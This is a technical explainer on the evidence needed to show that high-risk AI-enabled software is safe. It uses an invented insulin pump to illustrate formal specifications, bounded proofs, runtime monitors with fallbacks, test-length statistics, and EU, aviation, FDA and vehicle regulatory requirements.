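# Evidence for the safety of high-risk AI-enabled software: formal specifications, bounded proofs, runtime monitors and change control

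## What the four kinds of evidence are, and why testing alone is not enough

High-risk AI-enabled software is software that contains a component trained on data and that can injure or kill people when it fails. Such software now doses drugs, advises pilots and steers vehicles. The developer has to show that it is safe enough before it goes into use and again whenever it changes, and an assessor (a regulator, certification body or independent reviewer) has to judge whether the developer has done so. Engineers call this work assurance. An assurance artifact is any document, proof, test record or piece of software that the developer offers as evidence.

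Most developers start with testing, running the system many times and counting the failures. Testing finds mistakes that nobody thought to look for, and where an occasional failure is tolerable, it can also show that failures are rare enough. Where a failure must almost never happen, showing this by testing alone would take too long to be practical. Four other kinds of evidence help fill that gap: a formal specification, a proof or bounded check of safety invariants, a runtime monitor with a fallback, and a plan for changes and monitoring after release.

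### The parts of an AI-enabled system

The learned component is usually a neural network, a function with many numerical parameters that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. It is always part of a larger system, in which conventional code, written by programmers, feeds it data and acts on its output. Sensors measure the world, actuators such as motors and pumps change it, and people wear, configure or supervise the system.

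Insulin delivery shows how these parts fit together. People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's tissues absorb glucose, so they have to inject it, and an overdose can kill within hours. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated system that one person has used for daily dosing since November 2023. A sensor under the skin measures glucose. Every five minutes, a phone app passes recent readings to a neural network, which calculates a dose. Simple conventional code then limits the dose, and a driver, the code that communicates with the hardware, turns the limited dose into commands for the pump.

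Harm can start in any of these parts. A faulty driver that sent a three-unit command twice would deliver six units. The pump's needle can hit a vein and send insulin straight into the blood, and exercise can make the wearer's glucose fall faster than the software predicts. Venugopalan and colleagues found nine bugs while trying to prove their code correct, none of them in the core dosing algorithms. The bugs were in code that looked less critical but interacted with those algorithms, such as the user settings, so evidence about the neural network alone would have missed them all.

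The following sections use an invented insulin pump, simpler than GlucOS, as a running example. Its numbers are not clinical and were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Every five minutes, a sensor reports the wearer's glucose level and a neural network proposes a dose. A short piece of conventional code, the dose limiter, decides whether the pump delivers all, part or none of that dose. The network can affect the pump only through the limiter.

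Real designs divide the work this way. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes a controller in which a language model proposes insulin doses and a hard-coded layer reduces any dose that would push the insulin still active in the body above the patient's cap. Neural networks have also dosed real patients. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports what its researchers call the first clinical trial of a neural network that delivers insulin automatically. In the trial, 15 adults used it for 20 hours.

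### Four kinds of evidence

A formal specification is a requirement written in a mathematical language, so that someone can check a program against it. It has to be more precise than a requirement such as "The pump must not overdose the wearer", which doesn't define how much insulin is too much or over what period. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise specification for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. If the starting concentration in the blood is at or below a limit C_safe, and the doses are far enough apart for each to reach its peak before the next, then the total concentration must stay at or below C_safe at all times, however many doses are given. A condition like this, which must hold in every state the system can reach, is called a safety invariant. This one doesn't require the treatment to be effective, so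 a controller that never gave any vancomycin would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated. Readers of a specification therefore have to look for what it omits.

A proof or bounded check establishes whether the invariant holds. A test tries one input at a time, whereas a proof covers every input that the specification admits. An inductive proof shows that the condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it, so it always holds. In bounded model checking, a tool automatically searches for a violation within a fixed number of steps. It either produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that breaks the specification, or finds none within that number, in which case violations could still occur later. Sirman and colleagues proved their invariant by induction. Their proof required that, at any concentration c, the dose the network chooses never raises the concentration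 by more than C_safe − c. An automatic checker can verify this for the network, and a second tool then extends the result to an unlimited series of doses.

The value of such a proof depends on how accurately it models the patient, and *Vancomycert* treats the body as a single well-mixed compartment. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the general point in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may differ from the real ones.

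A runtime monitor with a fallback determines what happens if the condition, or an assumption behind its proof, stops holding during use. The monitor software checks the system's inputs, state or outputs during operation and raises an alarm or takes action. The fallback is a simpler, well-verified controller that takes over when the monitor rejects the learned controller. GlucOS applies this kind of check to the wearer's body. It compares the measured change in glucose with the change its model predicts, and shuts off the insulin if glucose is falling faster than predicted by 30 mg/dl per hour or more. After two hours in that state, it alerts the wearer and hands dosing over to them. This catches the effects of an unplanned run or a needle in a vein, which no proof about the network could cover. The first two kinds of evidence can also help build the monitor. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025),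 for example, describes a toolchain that generates monitors automatically from formal specifications.

A plan for changes and monitoring addresses whether the condition still holds after something has changed. Retraining replaces the network that a proof described, and a new sensor or a new group of patients can invalidate the assumptions. Outdated evidence often goes unnoticed. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) traces this problem to ordinary practice, in which developers cite a verification result in their safety argument but nothing triggers a new verification run when the system changes, so the claim remains without support. A plan lists the changes the developer expects, the checks to rerun for each and the data to collect once the product is in use. Some of this work can be automated. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification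 and Assurance Cases* (2025) presents a plugin that rebuilds the safety argument whenever a specification or its verification result changes. Some regulators give such plans a legal form, which the next section covers.

### How long a failure-free test would have to run

Suppose that every trial of a system fails with the same unknown probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen none can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of p that would have given so clean a record less than a 5% chance. The upper bound on p is therefore the value that satisfies

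(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. Surgeons use the same rule in reverse to estimate how high the risk of a complication could still be after n operations without one, which is 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to doctors as Hanley's formula.

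For p = 10⁻⁴, the rule requires about 30,000 trials. The invented pump makes 288 dosing decisions a day, so one pump would need to run for 104 days without a wrong dose. That is feasible, but the result is weak because a pump that just met the bound would still give a wrong dose about every 35 days. Early clinical trials provide much weaker evidence. The 15 adults in the Virginia trial had a total of 300 hours of use. If none of them suffered a serious overdose, and if each hour counts as an independent trial, the rule excludes only overdose rates above one per 100 hours. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a later pilot in which a very small neural network dosed six adults for a week each. On the same assumptions, that pilot would exclude only rates above one every two weeks.

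Aviation sets a much harder target, usually a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures. For minor failures, European rules for vertical take-off aircraft allow a rate of 10⁻³, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at 10⁻⁹, a given system has about a 0.1 chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems. Supporting 10⁻⁹ by testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours under the 3/p rule, or about 342,000 years.

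Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar result at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and calculated that one unit would run for an expected 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 units in parallel would reduce the expected time to the first failure to 114 years, but they noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten units.

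Littlewood and Strigini asked what a record without failures should lead a person to believe about future operation. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability that the next t hours will also pass without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so even odds of a billion hours without failure require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

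### Attempts to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli conceded that running trials faster than real time could work for a slow system, but showed that it does not help with a flight control system, which handles ten or more inputs a second and takes as long to test as to fly. The insulin pump is a slow system. If a computer can simulate one dosing decision in a millisecond, it can simulate 3 billion in 35 days, so the number of trials alone is not an obstacle for the pump.

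Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in operation, and that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment. Three billion simulated doses bound the failure rate for simulated patients, but that bound may not hold for real ones. If the simulator leaves out needles that hit veins, the test can't show how the software handles them, however long it runs.

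Independence is just as doubtful, because a wearer's glucose at noon depends on what it was five minutes earlier. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, dropped the independence assumption and found cases in which a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. A plausible explanation is that a long run of correlated trials without failures may only mean that the system never entered the conditions in which its failures cluster.

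Redundancy works well for hardware but is less dependable for software, because separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. If three programs voted on each output, and each failed independently once in a million runs, two would fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Two neural networks trained on data from the same patients seem no more likely to fail independently.

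Repairing each fault as it appears improves reliability quickly at first and then more slowly, because the frequent faults surface early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the hours logged before the repair no longer count fully as evidence. Retraining a neural network is a drastic repair because it can change the response to every input.

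Bayesian statistics allows an assessor to combine a test record with evidence from outside the test that gives prior reasons for confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how to do this cautiously, by calculating the worst prediction that any of a range of prior beliefs would yield. Most of the confidence must still come from the outside evidence, however. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, finds that this evidence would have to justify very strong beliefs before the first test mile. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants to establish a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe the million-hour figure before testing begins.

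More practically, they suggested designing systems so that no complex software needs such a figure. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which encouraged designers to use separate and redundant safety mechanisms. The dose limiter follows the same idea. The network can output bad doses often, as long as the limiter stops them, and the limiter is short enough to prove correct. Littlewood and Strigini doubted in 1993 that any real problem was yet small enough for a proof to give practically complete assurance. The dosing function in GlucOS now takes 25 lines, compared with 1,192 in the open-source system OpenAPS. Venugopalan and colleagues verified a copy of it that they had translated by hand into the verification language Dafny. They also had to assume that the glucose sensor and pump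 hardware work correctly.

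## Finding out what evidence the regulator expects

Before writing a specification or a proof, a developer has to find out whether the law treats the system as high-risk, which authority decides, what must be on file before release, which standards the authority accepts, and which of the relevant documents are still drafts. The EU's AI Act is a good place to start because it covers many industries. Aircraft, medical devices and road vehicles also have their own rules. None of these rules requires a mathematical proof about a learned component, but most allow one.

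### Whether the AI Act treats the system as high-risk

Most of the duties in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to high-risk systems. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes uses that cannot physically hurt anyone. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists exam-scoring and CV-sorting software alongside robot-assisted surgery.

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by an EU law listed in the Act's Annex I and must pass an assessment by an independent body. Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A provider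 (the Act's word for whoever puts the system on the market) that relies on this exemption must still document its own assessment before release and register the system.

The fictional insulin pump is high-risk because of product law. EU medical device rules put closed-loop systems, which measure the patient and adjust treatment automatically, in class III, the strictest class. An independent body must assess every class III device.

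*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, redefined "safety component". A component now counts as one if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience, performance optimisation or similar ends does not count unless its failure would endanger someone.

A pump maker seems unlikely to persuade the regulator by arguing that the neural network is a convenience that spares the wearer some arithmetic, or that the dose limiter stops any overdose the network proposes. The limiter can only reduce a dose, so a network that kept proposing zero would leave the wearer without insulin, which is also life-threatening.

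### Which authority decides

For the pump, a notified body makes the decision. This is an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products before sale. Under the amended Article 43, the notified body that already examines the pump as a medical device can check it against the AI Act in the same procedure, if the body's existing designation covered certain requirements, including independence and competence. The body must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

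Annex III systems get less outside scrutiny before release. Of these, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need a notified body's assessment, so the developer of a traffic-control system assesses it internally.

Aircraft and road vehicles are regulated differently. The laws that govern them are listed in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from almost all of the AI Act. The European Union intends each sector's own law to include equivalents of Articles 8 to 15 instead. Machinery joined Section B in July 2026, and its equivalent rules must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts new aviation rules. An aircraft developer therefore answers to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and a car maker to a national type-approval authority.

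### What must be on file before release

Five articles of the AI Act set out most of what a developer has to prepare. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the July 2026 amendments marked. Those amendments left the duties in the five articles largely unchanged.

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks, in both intended use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. This wording fits a failure rate better than a proof of an invariant, which involves no probability. The developer of a drug pump can test against a threshold such as "fewer than one wrong dose in 10,000"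 to meet the testing requirement, and file a proof that the pump never delivers more than the dose cap as evidence that a risk control works.

Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents. They include:

- the design specifications, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them
- the system architecture and the data used for training
- the validation and testing procedures, with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
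- any changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance
- the plan for monitoring the system after release.

A formal specification belongs with the design specifications, and the patient model that a proof relies on belongs with the assumptions. Annex IV has no heading for proofs, but it is sensible to put them beside the test reports, with the exact versions of the code and the checking tool so that an assessor can rerun the check. Small firms may give the same information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept.

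Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can later trace situations in which it became dangerous or changed substantially. A runtime monitor can supply much of this log. For the pump, it would record every alarm and every dose that the limiter reduced.

Under Article 15, the system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, and providers must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A monitor with a fallback fits that description well, although the article does not require one.

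Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, modifications and record-keeping. A provider that does not fully apply harmonised standards must also set out how it will otherwise comply. Neither these five articles nor Annex IV mentions formal methods, so a developer who offers a proof must explain to the assessor which requirement it supports.

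### When the duties begin

The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. According to the Official Journal, the amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July, three days after publication. Secondary sources are less reliable on the adoption date. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives it as 29 May, though its starting dates for the duties are the same.

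A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. For example, a pump launched in July 2028 would need no AI Act file until a significant design change, when it would need the full file, including the conformity assessment. The wording leaves open whether retraining a neural network counts as such a change, so a developer who expects to retrain cannot count on the exemption.

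Further guidelines and legal acts from the Commission could change what a pump maker has to file. The guidelines, due by 1 August 2027, will cover how to combine the AI Act with product law. The legal acts are due a day later and will specify where product law already gives equal protection and the AI Act's own duties can therefore be reduced.

### Which standards count

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards for the AI Act. The European Commission then reviews each finished standard against the Act, and the presumption applies only after the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

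According to European Parliament Research, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025.

By October 2026 one standard, EN 18286, had completed the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for the quality management systems of organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, when the Commission published its citation of the standard. EN 18286 helps a developer organise the work that Article 17 requires, but it does not specify how robust a dosing network must be or what evidence would demonstrate that robustness.

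That gap affects who can assess a product. Some product laws let makers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. For products that contain high-risk AI, the amended Article 43 allows this only if harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 is a standard for Article 17, so it is not enough on its own to allow self-assessment.

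The remaining standards are still being drafted. One is iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026), which covers the cybersecurity of AI systems ("pr" marks a draft). A developer can use a draft to anticipate an assessor's questions, but following it gives no legal presumption. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how the standards bodies work.

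### Aviation

Aviation's software standards assume that engineers can trace each piece of code to a written requirement. Nobody can do that for the individual parameters of a neural network, so regulators and industry are writing new rules for learned components.

In Europe, EASA opened a consultation in November 2025 on a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA presents it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal is a general framework and is not yet binding. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second notice, planned for 2026, would incorporate the framework into the regulations for each part of aviation. The rules EASA expects to amend range from pilot and air traffic controller licensing to aerodromes and ground equipment.

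EASA sorts AI applications by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a human, Level 2 systems work with a human as a team, and Level 3 systems act with greater autonomy. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes advice that pilot training organisations concentrate on Level 1 while the rules for higher levels are still being developed.

EASA's concept papers describe the evidence it wants in more detail. They are guidance for early applicants and have no legal force. In Issue 2, published in 2024 and covering Levels 1 and 2, EASA asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data, the training process and the trained model's behaviour. It treats formal methods as one possible way to show that a model is stable and robust. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace had already tried formal methods in a 2023 project called ForMuLA, on a neural network that estimates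 the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. EASA proposed Issue 3 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August, with a consolidation phase planned afterwards, so the text may still change.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly drafting a standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, that describes a process for developing aeronautical products that contain machine learning. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, and only up to design assurance level (DAL) C. These levels set how rigorous development must be, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Until the two bodies publish the standard and an authority recognises it, applicants have to agree their methods with the authority case by case.

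Because the draft goes no higher than DAL C, testing can still provide much of the evidence. Level C normally corresponds to a "major" failure, which on large aircraft is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. Under the 3/p rule, supporting that rate takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 units running in parallel could complete in about four months.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is moving more gradually than EASA. Under its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, which proposes no general framework like EASA's, the FAA plans to work within its existing requirements, begin with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers freeze before release, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. Both agencies already accept formal analysis in place of some tests for conventional code, such as a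 monitor, under a supplement called DO-333. A developer aiming at both markets can therefore apply proofs to the conventional code around the network, where the path to approval is clearest.

### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may go on sale in the United States. In January 2025 it published a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what a maker should submit for a device with a learned component. As of October 2026 the FDA had not finalised it. Even a final guidance would contain only recommendations, so a maker could propose another way of meeting the law.

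Under the draft, the maker should describe the device, its users and what the AI does in it, and assess the risks, including the risk that a user misunderstands the output. The maker should also explain how it collected its data, whether the data represent the intended patients, and how it kept training data separate from test data. It then describes the model and its training, and validates the model by measuring performance on independent data, both overall and for relevant groups of patients. A submission would also cover usability, cybersecurity and plans for monitoring performance. A maker who expects to update the model can add a predetermined change control plan.

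This is mainly a request for statistical evidence. For the invented pump, that evidence would show how well the network doses adults, children or people who exercise a lot. A proof about the dose limiter would not show any of this. The proof fits better into the general software documentation that the FDA described in a 2023 final guidance. That documentation covers requirements, architecture, risk analysis and test results, with more detail where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. The FDA's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps also recommends an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. A proof can support one of those claims directly.

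The FDA keeps a list of standards it recognises, and a maker can declare conformity with a listed standard instead of submitting all the underlying evidence. The list includes IEC 62304, which sets out a life cycle for medical device software.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and invited comment on it. The paper is relevant to anyone building a dosing controller on a language model, as some researchers have done, but it creates no duties, and developers cannot yet treat it as a list of what to submit.

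### Road vehicles

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 has set the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. It requires a safety management system, documentation of the design and its hazards, and tests. It also gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation. To support that figure with driving data alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death.

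A draft UN regulation on automated driving is meant to give many countries a common basis for approval. It calls for an audited safety management system, a safety case (the vehicle industry's term for an assurance case), tests on tracks and public roads, and reports from vehicles in service. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. New UN vehicle regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so if this one is adopted in June, it would become binding in early 2027 at the earliest, and only in countries that apply it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and don't need approval before sale.

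Two voluntary documents help with the content of a safety case. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It extends existing vehicle safety standards to learned components, with particular attention to data and to the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document that ISO can later turn into a full standard. The American body UL Standards & Engagement published UL 4600 in 2020 and its third edition in 2023. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product and lists topics the case must address, but lets the developer choose the methods.

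### Where formal methods stand

In the last column of the table, "credited" means that the document names formal methods as an acceptable way to produce evidence.

| Sector | Document | Legal force in December 2026 | Evidence named | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many sectors, EU | AI Act, Articles 9, 11, 12, 15 and 17 | Law; these duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028 | Risk management, technical documentation, logs, test reports, quality management | Not mentioned |
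| Many sectors, EU | EN 18286 | Voluntary; gives a presumption of compliance | Quality management procedures | Not required |
| Aviation, EU | NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Evidence of AI trustworthiness | Not required |
| Aviation, EU | EASA concept papers | Guidance; Issue 3 is provisional | Learning assurance for data, training and model | Credited in Issue 2 |
| Aviation, EU and US | ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Records of the development process, up to DAL C | Not required |
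| Aviation, US | FAA roadmap | Policy, not binding | Safety assurance under existing requirements | Not required |
| Medicine, US | FDA lifecycle guidance | Draft; a final version would not bind either | Risk assessment, data, model description, performance validation, monitoring plans | Not required |
| Medicine, US | FDA paper on generative AI | None; invites comment | None prescribed | Not required |
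| Road vehicles, international | UN regulation on automated driving | Binding only once in force, in countries that apply it | Safety management system, safety case, tests, in-service reports | Not required |
| Road vehicles, international | ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Safety argument, evidence about data and model | Not required |
| Autonomous products, US | UL 4600 | Voluntary | Safety case | Not required; a proof can support the case |

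## Writing the formal specification

Once a developer knows what an assessor will accept, someone has to write down exactly what the system must do, as a formula. If the formula omits a way the system could harm the wearer, a system proved to satisfy it could still cause that harm.

### From hazard to formula

Writing the specification starts with hazard analysis, a search for system states that could lead to harm. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) names too much and too little insulin as the main hazards of automated insulin delivery. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) turned an analysis of the same two hazards into formulas in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*. They listed the variables that determine whether a dosing command is dangerous: the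 glucose level, the insulin still active in the body (insulin on board), and how fast each is changing. They then went through combinations of these variables and the possible commands, and wrote rules against the dangerous ones. One of their twelve rules forbids the controller to stop insulin while glucose is above its target and insulin on board is below a threshold.

The invented pump needs the same steps on a smaller scale. The hazard is an overdose, and the requirement in words is "The wearer must never have more than 6.0 units of insulin on board." The variables are the insulin on board at step n, I(n), and the dose the pump delivers in that step, d(n). Steps are five minutes apart, and a simple model of the body links the variables:

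I(n+1) = 0.9 I(n) + d(n).

In each step the body uses up a tenth of the active insulin and the pump adds a dose. The formula is

always I(n) ≤ 6.0.

The specification should also state its assumptions. No sensor measures insulin on board, so the software calculates it from past doses. This estimate is safe to rely on only if the pump delivers no more than the software commands, the wearer takes no other insulin, and the wearer's body clears insulin at least as fast as modeled. Zhou and colleagues likewise assume that the sensor data are free of faults or protected by some other method. Someone has to check each assumption, either before release or with a monitor during use.

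### Choosing a form

Preconditions and postconditions work well for specifying a single function. A precondition must be true when the function starts, and a postcondition must be true when it finishes. The dose limiter receives a requested dose r and returns the dose d. Its precondition is 0 ≤ I ≤ 6.0 and r ≥ 0, and its postcondition is 0 ≤ d ≤ r and 0.9 I + d ≤ 6.0. With I = 5.7 units on board, the limiter may return at most 0.87 units. A programmer can check the limiter against these conditions without knowing anything about the neural network.

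A state invariant suits a limit that must hold at every moment regardless of earlier events, such as the pump's 6.0-unit cap. The next section shows how to prove that the cap holds from the limiter's postcondition.

Temporal logic suits requirements about order. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators such as "always" (G), "eventually" (F), "next" (X) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic. For example, "After a blockage alarm, the pump gives no insulin until the wearer confirms" becomes

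G(alarm → (d = 0 U confirmed)).

The standard "until" also requires the confirmation to come eventually, which no pump can guarantee. A weaker version allows the wait to last forever. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses the weaker version to formalise a Virginia law that requires drivers to pull over and remain stopped until an emergency vehicle has passed. The word "unless" can also cause errors. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) gives an aerospace requirement in which it means "until a condition occurs", but a language model misread it as a plain "not".

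Signal temporal logic (STL) suits requirements with measured quantities and deadlines. It replaces LTL's true-or-false facts with inequalities over signals, and gives each temporal operator a time window. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, show how the phrases "within half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots" end up in the formula

F[0,1800] (altitude > 3048.0 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89).

The units are now seconds, metres and metres per second, so a mistake in any of three conversions would change the requirement.

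### Measuring the margin

STL can also measure by how much a recorded signal, or trace, satisfies or violates a formula. This measure is called the robustness value. For the condition I ≤ 6.0 at one step, it is the margin below the limit, 6.0 − I. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) explains that temporal operators work like "and" and "or" along the time axis, so "always" takes the smallest value in the window and "eventually" takes the largest. A positive value means that the trace satisfies the formula, a negative value means that it does not, and zero is inconclusive.

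Suppose the wearer starts with 2.0 units on board and the pump delivers 2.7 units and then 1.65. The trace is 2.0, 4.5, 5.7, and the distances to the limit are 4.0, 1.5 and 0.3. The robustness is the smallest of these, 0.3.

*Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) relates this value to how far a signal can shift before the verdict changes. The cap would still hold if every value on the pump's trace were off by less than 0.3 units. If the software's estimate of insulin on board can be off by 0.5 units, a margin of 0.3 is too small. Testers can also use robustness to find the runs that came closest to failure.

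The value describes only one trace, so it doesn't prove anything about others. It can also mislead when a formula mixes units. If glucose is 20 mg/dl from its limit and insulin is 0.3 units from its own, the minimum is 0.3, even though the two margins are in different units. Rescaling the signals first makes the margins comparable.

### Requiring useful doses

A pump that never doses also satisfies the cap. Starting from 2.0 units, insulin on board falls to 1.8 and then 1.62, which gives a robustness of 4.0, far better than the working pump's 0.3. The specification therefore needs a second requirement, for example that when glucose is above 180 mg/dl and insulin on board is below 2.0 units, the pump delivers at least 0.5 units in a single step within 15 minutes. With g for glucose, and three steps for 15 minutes, this is

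G((g > 180 ∧ I < 2.0) → F[0,3] (d ≥ 0.5)).

The limiter can only reduce doses, so this formula constrains the network and the limiter together.

Another option is to specify the result for the patient. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) extends STL to count how long a condition holds. In its artificial pancreas example, glucose must be between 70 and 180 mg/dl for at least 70% of a 24-hour period, below 70 for less than 4% and above 180 for less than 25%. With a reading every five minutes, at least 202 of the day's 288 readings must be in range. These requirements are closer to what a doctor cares about, but meeting them also depends on what the wearer eats, so a proof about the software alone cannot show that they will be met. They are better suited to simulations and to monitoring patients.

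### Tracing operating conditions down to network inputs

A proof holds only under the conditions it assumes. The operational design domain (ODD) states those conditions, so the full claim is "If the system is within its ODD, the property holds." If the proof for a pump assumes glucose readings between 40 and 400 mg/dl, it does not cover the pump's behaviour at 30 mg/dl.

EASA separates the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its learned component, whereas the car industry uses "ODD" for the whole system. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, show how to derive the component's ODD from the system's operational domain. Their example is PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of advice for pilots. They list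 the system's operating conditions in a table, decide which ones are relevant to each network, and convert those into quantities the network can use.

The system as a whole covers aircraft that fly between 10,000 and 66,000 feet and climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute. The network that gives vertical advice needs only the difference in altitude between two aircraft, and covers at most the next 60 seconds. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends at the maximum rate, their relative altitude changes by 10,000 feet in that time, so the network's range for relative altitude is −10,000 to 10,000 feet.

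Werner and colleagues assume perfect GPS and a pilot who reacts instantly. At that closing speed, a pilot who took five seconds to react would lose 833 feet of separation, so a proof that uses these ranges would need to allow for the delay.

Their table also treats each range separately and cannot express that one range depends on another, or how conditions change over time. They suggest translating the table into a formal language so that an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints, can check the table for contradictions. Experts still have to judge whether a condition is missing.

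Units need checking at every step. Werner and colleagues reproduce another project's input ranges for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, and label the speeds as feet per minute. The ACAS Xu networks that researchers usually verify take speeds in feet per second. The speeds go up to 1,200, which in feet per minute would be about 12 knots.

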